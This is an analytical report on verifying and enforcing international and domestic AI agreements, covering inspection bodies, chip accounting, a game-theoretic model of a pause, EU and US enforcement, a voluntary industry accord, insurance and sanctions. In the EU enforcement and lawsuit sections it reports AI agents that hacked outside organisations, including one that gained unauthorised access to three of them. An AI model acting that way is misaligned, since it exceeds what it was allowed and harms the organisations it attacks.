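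However, the United States doesn't refuse every arrangement. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Before the two presidents met in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Notification is much less demanding than inspection, because each country decides what to tell the other.

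China says it wants more international governance, with the UN as the main channel. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for aligned technical standards, more say for developing countries, and action against terrorists and cross-border criminal groups that misuse AI. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

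Fu attached conditions that would make inspections difficult. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported in November that he opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers. This is plainly a complaint about American chip controls, and a body that tracked chips would probably want to use the same controls. The first of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' principles for AI governance is sovereign equality, meaning that every country takes part on an equal footing. Xinhua's reports of the two speeches mention no offer by Fu to open Chinese data centres to foreigners. China may well support a UN body that sets standards and shares technology but oppose one with inspectors.

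### What existing bodies can inspect

Governments have built several kinds of oversight body for other dangerous activities.

| Body or treaty | What inspectors or reviewers check | Who can order an inspection | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Declared nuclear material, plus related sites in countries that accept an additional protocol | The agency, within the limits of each country's agreement | Its 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council |
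| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical plants and declared weapons | The organisation for routine visits; any member for a challenge inspection | Members can suspend a country's rights and refer grave cases to the UN |
| Test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Signals from its monitoring stations that could reveal a nuclear explosion | Nobody yet, because the treaty isn't in force | Discussion among members; possible referral to the UN once the treaty is in force |
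| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | FATF and its regional partners, on a regular schedule | Public grey and black lists, which make banks and investors wary |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | National aviation regulators | ICAO, under agreements with its members | Published warnings; other countries may restrict flights |
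| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody; a member can complain to the UN Security Council | The Council may investigate, unless a permanent member vetoes it |

The IAEA's experience in North Korea shows that inspectors can correctly detect a violation and still be unable to stop it. In 1992, they found that the country's plutonium didn't match its declaration. The next year they asked to see two suspicious sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's board reported this to the Security Council, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

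The OPCW has a stronger record on declared weapons. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes, everything its members had declared. It did worse with Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Its members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, countries can't inspect one another. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of violations and proposed that the Security Council investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour.

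In some ways, biology is a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. A biological weapons laboratory can be small, and its equipment looks like that of a vaccine company. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and an AI treaty without them could fail in the same way. Companies and armies would object to AI inspections for the same reasons they objected to biological ones.

ICAO and FATF mostly check how governments supervise their own industries. In 2015 ICAO warned of serious problems at Thailand's aviation regulator, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning two years later without having to inspect every Thai plane.

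FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but its lists matter because banks read them. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

### Which nuclear tools fit AI

People have argued for years about an "IAEA for AI", mostly in general terms. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side but looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec judges how hard each counterpart would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready. The paper discusses three in detail.

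| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports on matters that countries needn't declare | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use, outside audits and known misuse | Medium, because companies must agree |
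| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data centre | Low, because a body must have the power to demand it |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the pattern is convincing. Anyone could start the database now, but it would contain only public information. The hardware list would be far more useful for detecting cheating, but it requires an institution that governments have not created.

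More broadly, Krawec recommends copying the way the IAEA combines three kinds of information: countries' declarations, the agency's own measurements, and everything else, including news and tips from other states. If a country declares 10,000 chips and shows inspectors 10,000, but shipping records show that it imported 12,000, it still has to explain the difference.

The method nuclear inspectors use to track material also works well for chips. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add arrivals, subtract departures and compare the result with a new count. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500, it should have 11,500, so a count of 11,450 means 50 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are whole objects with serial numbers. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid, measurement errors can hide small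 losses.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The same accounting does not reveal stolen software. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount left, but copying a model's parameters leaves the original and every chip in place. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so a copy fits on a drive the size of a phone. An oversight body can ask developers to guard their models, but it can't recover a stolen model by finding one copy, because others may exist.

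Most uses of AI are also lawful. Undeclared weapons-grade plutonium is alarming wherever inspectors find it, but a cluster of chips might be used to design medicines or to write malware.

The limits would also change much faster. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. A site with 1,000 H100s could train it in 12 days. If every parliament had to approve each new threshold, the treaty would never keep up, so its members would have to let a technical committee adjust the threshold within an agreed range.

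A political difference may matter even more. The nuclear treaty mainly subjects countries without nuclear weapons to inspection. The five that it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI body would have to start with the leading powers, because they have most of the frontier developers and chips. New START is the better precedent for that, because it allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. But inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

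The nuclear bargain gave other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return, and Krawec suggests studying that programme for lessons on AI. An AI body could offer poorer members computing time and independent evaluations, which would address China's demand for equal development rights and the Finnish-Norwegian signatories' concern about unequal access. This would give countries without frontier developers a much better reason to join than a promise of more inspections.

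### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a body that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for national oversight of civilian AI.
2. Auditors examine each country's laws and whether its regulator enforces them.
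3. The body certifies countries that meet the standard.
4. Certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs needed to build AI.

A country might require tests before release but have a regulator with three employees that has never asked for a test result. Its law would pass the audit, but its enforcement would fail, so the auditors would refuse a certificate until the country hired and trained more people. Its companies would lose customers and chips without a certificate, so they would have a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator instead of a weaker one.

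This design protects secrets better than sending foreign inspectors into laboratories, because the national regulator sees the sensitive material and the international auditors mostly review how the regulator handled it. Governments also keep control of their own companies, which makes the design easier to reconcile with American and Chinese objections.

But auditors can rate a regulator highly even when it is too close to its industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration was one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A country with one prized AI developer would be similarly tempted to trust it.

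The import limit is also hard to enforce because border officials have no way to tell whether a product, such as a car part, was designed with an uncertified model. Withholding chips is far more practical because few companies make them. Either measure might break world trade rules unless it fits an exception, such as the one for essential security. A trade limit that works on a small country would be very expensive to use against the United States or China. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so an army's hackers could keep working while their country held a valid certificate.

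### Membership, votes and the cost of consensus

A small club of countries with frontier developers and chip factories could agree faster than 193 UN members, and it would cover most frontier training. Including Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, would be difficult even in a small club, because Taiwan isn't a UN member and China would object to treating it as a state. The IAEA faced the same problem, and it inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under a special arrangement involving the United States. An AI body would need something similar, or its chip records would leave out the most important manufacturer.

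The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, show how slow a large group can be when every member can block a decision. The talks began in Geneva in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. Many governments want binding rules, but the United States and Russia have both resisted them.

The convention that hosts the talks has about 128 parties, and a group that large is unlikely to reach consensus even when its members are reasonable. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In a group of 20, it would be 82%. Real objections come from interests rather than chance, so leaving out small, agreeable countries would help less than this suggests, and one determined great power could block even a group of three.

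Majority voting can get a treaty adopted when consensus fails, as it did for the nuclear test ban. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* describes how a single state could block the negotiations indefinitely in 1996, until Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But thirty years later, the treaty still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, haven't ratified it.

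The test-ban organisation built its monitoring network even though the test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The most useful lesson for AI is probably that governments could share test methods, incident reports and voluntary chip records while they argue about a treaty. They should also avoid a rule like the test-ban treaty's, which lets any one of 44 countries keep it out of force.

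The IAEA's board has no vetoes, but if it refers a violation to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block action. An AI body that relied on the Council for enforcement therefore could not punish the two countries it was mainly created to check. Members would have to impose penalties together outside the Council.

### Challenge inspections and trade secrets

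In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). They never agreed on a number. That summer they instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement may have to make the same choice, starting with very large training runs and leaving out smaller ones that nobody can yet detect.

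For AI, it would be better to let an inspection go ahead unless the oversight body's council votes to stop it than to require a vote to start one, perhaps with a fine for frivolous requests. The chemical weapons organisation already does this. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council votes against it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes 31 votes, so it proceeds if 11 members refuse to vote against it. Under the test-ban treaty, 30 of 51 council members must vote for an inspection, so 22 can prevent one by abstaining. A powerful country could persuade 22 members to abstain much more easily than it could persuade 31 to vote against an inspection.

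The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would be too slow for AI. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host can then delay access to the site for up to 108 hours. A five-day delay may be acceptable for chips, because inspectors can watch the exits and a few thousand servers are hard to move, but an operator could delete a model and its records in minutes. An AI treaty would need either tamper-proof records made in advance or access within hours.

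The host will want to protect its secrets during a visit. The chemical treaty allows *managed access*, under which the host's officials may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and negotiate which rooms inspectors see. They must then make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. For AI, this could mean analysing the evidence in a neutral data centre, as described earlier, so that inspectors receive the results but not the code.

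Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. Reporters revealed in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. That mission relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments. A stolen AI model would be much more valuable than those communications and would fit on one small drive, so inspectors should bring only equipment that the host has examined and leave it behind.

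Countries need a way to appeal against an adverse finding, especially one that could cut off their chip supply. An appeal against an inspection should not delay it, because the evidence might disappear. An appeal against a penalty can reasonably delay the penalty for a few weeks while different experts repeat the analysis. Trade courts are not a good substitute. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hasn't been able to hear a case since 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges.

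### Money, staff and neutral countries

At current UN contribution rates, the United States and China would together pay about 42% of the budget. Either could weaken the body by paying late, as both have done at the UN. A levy on chips would be harder to use as leverage. Charging $10 a year for each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would raise about $200 million, somewhat more than the IAEA spends on nuclear safeguards. The levy would be tiny relative to the price of a chip, which is tens of thousands of dollars. Governments would still have to collect the money, and owners of hidden chips would pay nothing on them.

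Hiring is likely to be harder than raising money. Relatively few people can judge whether a training log is genuine, and the companies under inspection pay many times a UN salary. Countries can reject individual IAEA inspectors, which protects them from suspected spies but also lets them refuse the best experts. An AI oversight body could limit each country to a few rejections a year and ban inspectors for, say, two years from joining a developer they had inspected.

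The Lowy Institute argues that countries without frontier developers make better verifiers, because a country with its own developers might inspect them leniently or use inspections to study their rivals. Australia has no frontier models, hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban and has an office with long experience of nuclear and chemical verification. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could try out methods such as power monitoring.

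The argument about incentives is sound, but Australia is an imperfect example. The Lowy Institute itself says that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust an American ally equally. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification. Its access to frontier models also depends on cooperation from developers such as Anthropic, which has agreed to joint safety evaluations. A country without frontier developers has less to gain from cheating, but also fewer people able to recognise it.

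Mixed inspection teams could solve part of this problem. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other since 1991 through a joint agency, and the IAEA also inspects both. The United States and China could set up a similar arrangement, in which specialists from each country inspect the other's sites and inspectors from third countries confirm their findings. The rivalry would be useful because it would make each side's inspectors more suspicious.

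### Which designs could reach criminals

The nuclear, chemical and test-ban verification systems mainly monitor states. Similar systems for AI would help against crime mostly by keeping the most dangerous models from spreading, and that benefit would end once a developer published such a model.

Treaties can require countries to pass criminal laws. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must punish people who break its bans, and in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw efforts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could do the same for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids if no permanent member vetoed it. However, most countries already outlaw such attacks but often fail to investigate them.

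FATF's method fits that problem best. Its reviewers check whether banks know their customers, whether police open cases and whether the country answers requests from foreign investigators, rather than looking for individual money launderers. An AI certifier could ask how quickly a country preserves data for foreign police, how many requests it answers within 30 days, and whether its providers look for fraud. In the case of the Canadian teacher and the cloned voice, those questions matter far more than how many chips a country has. A country that sheltered hackers could fail this kind of review even if its data centres passed inspection.

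FATF's results justify only modest hopes. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Governments learn to write the laws that reviewers look for. Some have also used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities and critics, and an AI certifier that rewarded countries for monitoring chatbot users would give them another excuse.

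## Penalties, deterrence and the time left to respond

Inspectors, auditors and police can establish that someone broke a rule, but the finding matters only if it leads to a consequence. The prospect of that consequence deters a violation when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by skipping a required test and lose 40 if a regulator caught it. The 40 covers everything the developer would lose, including lost sales and any part of the gain it has to give back. The chance of being caught must exceed 25% (10/40) to deter the developer. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 8, so the developer still gains by skipping the test. Raising the chance to 30% increases the expected penalty to 12, which is more than the gain.

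The 25% figure assumes that a certain penalty follows at once, which is rare.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty after detection | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% |
| The penalty comes five years later, and the developer discounts future losses by 15% a year | About 20 | About 50% |
| Courts overturn half of all findings | 20 | 50% |
| The enforcer acts on only one finding in five | 8 | No rate is high enough |

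False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest developers expect to lose something too. If a regulator wrongly punished 10% of honest developers, each would expect to lose 4, and the regulator would have to detect more than 35% of cheaters before cheating became the worse choice.

A larger penalty can make up for poor detection only to a limited extent, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and a government may hesitate to impose a penalty that also hurts its own economy.

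### Li Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two rival governments that agree to pause frontier AI development. The motivating example is Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind, with both continuing safety research.

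1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring.
3. Each then chooses whether to pause or to continue development in secret.
4. If only one cheats, monitoring may expose it in time. The other country can then restart its own development or keep waiting.

The only penalty for cheating in this game is that the rival ends its own pause too, so the cheater ends up in a race instead of taking the lead unopposed. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

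Undetected cheating therefore raises a country's payoff by 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5), and getting caught lowers it by 2.2 (3.2 − 1.0). By the condition above, the probability of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Detection must also come early enough for the other country to respond.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that it would produce about a country that kept cheating. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32% when *m* = 0.383/*w*. There is also an upper limit on *m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At a cost of 27 per unit of *m*, the most it will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible when

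0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556, which means *w* ≥ 6.9 months

The *response window*, *w*, is the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause it is 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and those ideas run out as the gap closes.

The time to respond shrinks even if both countries keep their promises. Their AI stays at the same level, but compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that this doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts late in the pause therefore has many more chips than one that starts early, and needs less time to catch up.

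| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

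### How firm the 18.9 months are

The payoffs and the monitoring cost are invented, and Gan doesn't present the date as a forecast. The variations are more informative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The country that discovers cheating needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
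| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research, and monitoring confirms it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, rather than 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

The last row is a bad sign for an agreement between near equals. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement begin, which is a good reason to fund the measuring devices and neutral data centres described earlier. But two months of argument over whether a finding was real would shorten the agreement by eight months.

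In the model, the window to respond shrinks because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stay the same length, so a reliable chip registry would help with deterrence as well as detection.

Gan's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat matters more than anything in the table. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The 18.9 months therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for a military cyberattack before its rival caught up.

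Deterrence in this model also offers limited protection, because at 32% detection a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example it is, because the leader values restarting at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. But when Gan uses the scenario's own risks, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. The model also leaves out false findings and the secrets that inspections might expose, both of which would make a real agreement harder.

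### Fines and market bans in the European Union

Domestic regulators can penalise a company more easily than a government can penalise a rival state, because a company can't respond by starting an arms race. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to penalise providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says evaluators can also get access to source code.

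The Commission can also keep a model off the European market. It can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Losing market access is usually the bigger threat. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If releasing a model without a required evaluation would earn it an extra €100 million, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying exceeded one in three. If it instead stood to lose €2 billion of European sales, a chance above 5% would be enough. But European customers would lose the product too, so the Commission has reason to reserve this penalty for serious cases.

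The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission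 asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

Critics think this is too slow. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. The open letter calling for the EU to verify companies' own declarations also calls for it to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans.

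Three months of questions is a reasonable start for a new regulator with so few staff, especially as lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing before release. The dispute itself weakens deterrence, because if companies think there is an even chance that a court will reject a finding, the detection rate needed to deter them doubles.

### State law in America

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. New York's law will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly punish companies that fail to publish a safety plan, follow it or report an incident.

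| | Enforcer | Main tools | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, access to models, orders to reduce risk, market bans | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | Companies' own plans and incident reports; lawsuits | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million |

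A single $1 million fine won't deter a violation that brings in $100 million, even if detection is certain. The state laws therefore depend heavily on the bad publicity and private lawsuits that could follow a violation.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes one such lawsuit already under way, a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against computer misuse and argue that the agents' autonomy is not an adequate defence. If they win, other victims could seek damages without waiting for an attorney general to act.

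### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text sets out four voluntary steps. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from hacking into computer systems.

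The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress can't agree on any, according to Duball.

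Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. Wheeler is right that the text is weak, since a company could hire an auditor to check one narrow control and still claim to have kept its promise. Congressman Ro Khanna proposed a simple improvement in which the auditors would report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders.

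Existing law could still provide a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public promises mislead consumers, and has often done so over privacy promises. Duball notes that Trump did not include the commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse.

### Reputation, procurement and insurance

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Without either, pressure would have to come from customers, the public and insurers.

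Reputation is the weakest of these, because the public can't punish a breach it never hears about, and under the accord the audit reports go to the company's own board. The News International cites a September poll in which three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had done too little to prevent serious damage. That distrust could add to public pressure, but if most people already think badly of the whole industry, one company has less to lose by breaking its word. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* adds that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by creating the appearance of accountability.

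Government purchasing is more promising. A government could buy AI only from companies whose auditors confirm that they comply with the accord. In the United States, a company that knowingly lied about its compliance to win a federal contract could have to pay three times the government's loss. This approach would work best on companies that want public contracts, but a president could also use it to punish a company for its politics.

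Compulsory insurance could make AI developers pay each year for the risk of a future disaster. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safety measure that costs $30 million and halves the risk would save it only $5 million. If the law required full insurance, the measure could save it about $50 million in premiums, so the company would have a good reason to buy it.

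AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours mandatory insurance for this reason. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they would keep monitoring a developer and could refuse to continue its cover until it fixed a safety problem. Dattani's (2026) *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* suggests that frontier companies insure one another through a shared fund, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would have its own money at stake in the others' safety.

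The obstacle is finding someone to promise the $100 billion. Insurers have little past data for pricing such a disaster, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes them pulling back from AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether competition for market share could weaken the incentive. In the near future, insurance could probably discipline ordinary AI companies better than it could cover a catastrophe, unless governments covered the largest losses.

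### Penalties between states

No insurer or attorney general can discipline a government. Other governments have to do it, and each possible penalty harms someone besides the violator.

A country that broke an AI agreement could lose its supply of advanced chips. Chipmakers would lose sales, and the country's hospitals and universities would lose computing power along with its AI developers. This could be a powerful threat against a country that still has access. It is weaker against China, which has less left to lose because the United States has already imposed so many limits for other reasons. China also has little reason to believe that complying with an agreement would restore its supply. An exporter could abuse the penalty by using a doubtful safety finding as an excuse to hold back a commercial rival.

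The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with most countries outside it. Staying out therefore meant losing suppliers and customers. This helped persuade nearly every country to join, as did money for poorer members. Negotiators also considered banning trade in goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. Members decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

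An AI agreement could restrict trade in chips, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. A ban on goods designed with a forbidden model would be harder to enforce because, as with circuit boards cleaned with those chemicals, inspecting the goods would not reliably show how they were made. Trade restrictions also raise prices for consumers in member countries and reduce sales for exporters elsewhere. Governments could abuse them to protect their own AI companies from competition.

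A public list of countries with weak AI oversight, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force's lists, would work only if chip suppliers and cloud companies, as well as banks, acted on it. It would mostly hurt people with no say in AI policy, such as small exporters that foreign banks drop. Powerful countries can also avoid being listed. In 2023 the Task Force suspended Russia's membership but did not put the country on either of its lists, although Ukraine had asked it to blacklist Russia.

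Only the UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. The target country's population usually suffers most from them. Because any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions, the Council may end up punishing only countries that none of them protects. A veto can also stop the monitoring of existing sanctions, as it did in March 2024, when Russia blocked the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea.

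As with the restart in Gan's model, the question for all four penalties is whether anyone would actually carry them out. A chip ban that costs the exporter billions may be less believable than a smaller penalty agreed in advance, such as suspending new deliveries for 90 days. A small penalty that starts automatically would also avoid months of bargaining while the time left to respond shrinks.

### Pressure on providers and host countries

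None of these penalties directly deters an anonymous criminal. To punish a fraudster, someone has to identify him as well as detect the fraud. Suppose he earns $50,000 a year from fraud and each year has a 0.5% chance of conviction. To deter him, the punishment would have to feel worse than losing $10 million (50,000/0.005), and few realistic sentences would. AI may reduce the chance of conviction further. A European Parliament briefing that Uuk summarises finds that AI lets some criminals distance themselves from their acts, which makes it harder to link them to the crime.

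Regulators can find and fine an AI provider or a hosting company. If a provider saved $2 million a year by neglecting its checks and faced a $10 million fine, a more than 20% chance of being caught each year would deter it. Regulators could achieve that fairly cheaply by opening test accounts that behave like known fraud rings and seeing whether the provider closes them. They should fine providers for ignoring warnings or failing to keep records, not for every fraud they miss, because no provider can catch them all.

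Governments already penalise some companies that help criminals hide. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian hosting company that they accused of supporting ransomware attacks. Such sanctions freeze assets and deter banks from dealing with the company, which makes its service harder to pay for even if nobody goes to prison.

Governments can also put pressure on host countries through such companies. In October 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds, and American prosecutors sought about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Three months later, Cambodia arrested the company's chairman and sent him to China. Chinese pressure may have mattered more than the sanctions, but Cambodia depends on foreign trade and investment,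 which other governments could threaten to restrict. It is much harder to pressure a government that shelters hackers because they attack its rivals and that has already lost most of its trade with those rivals.
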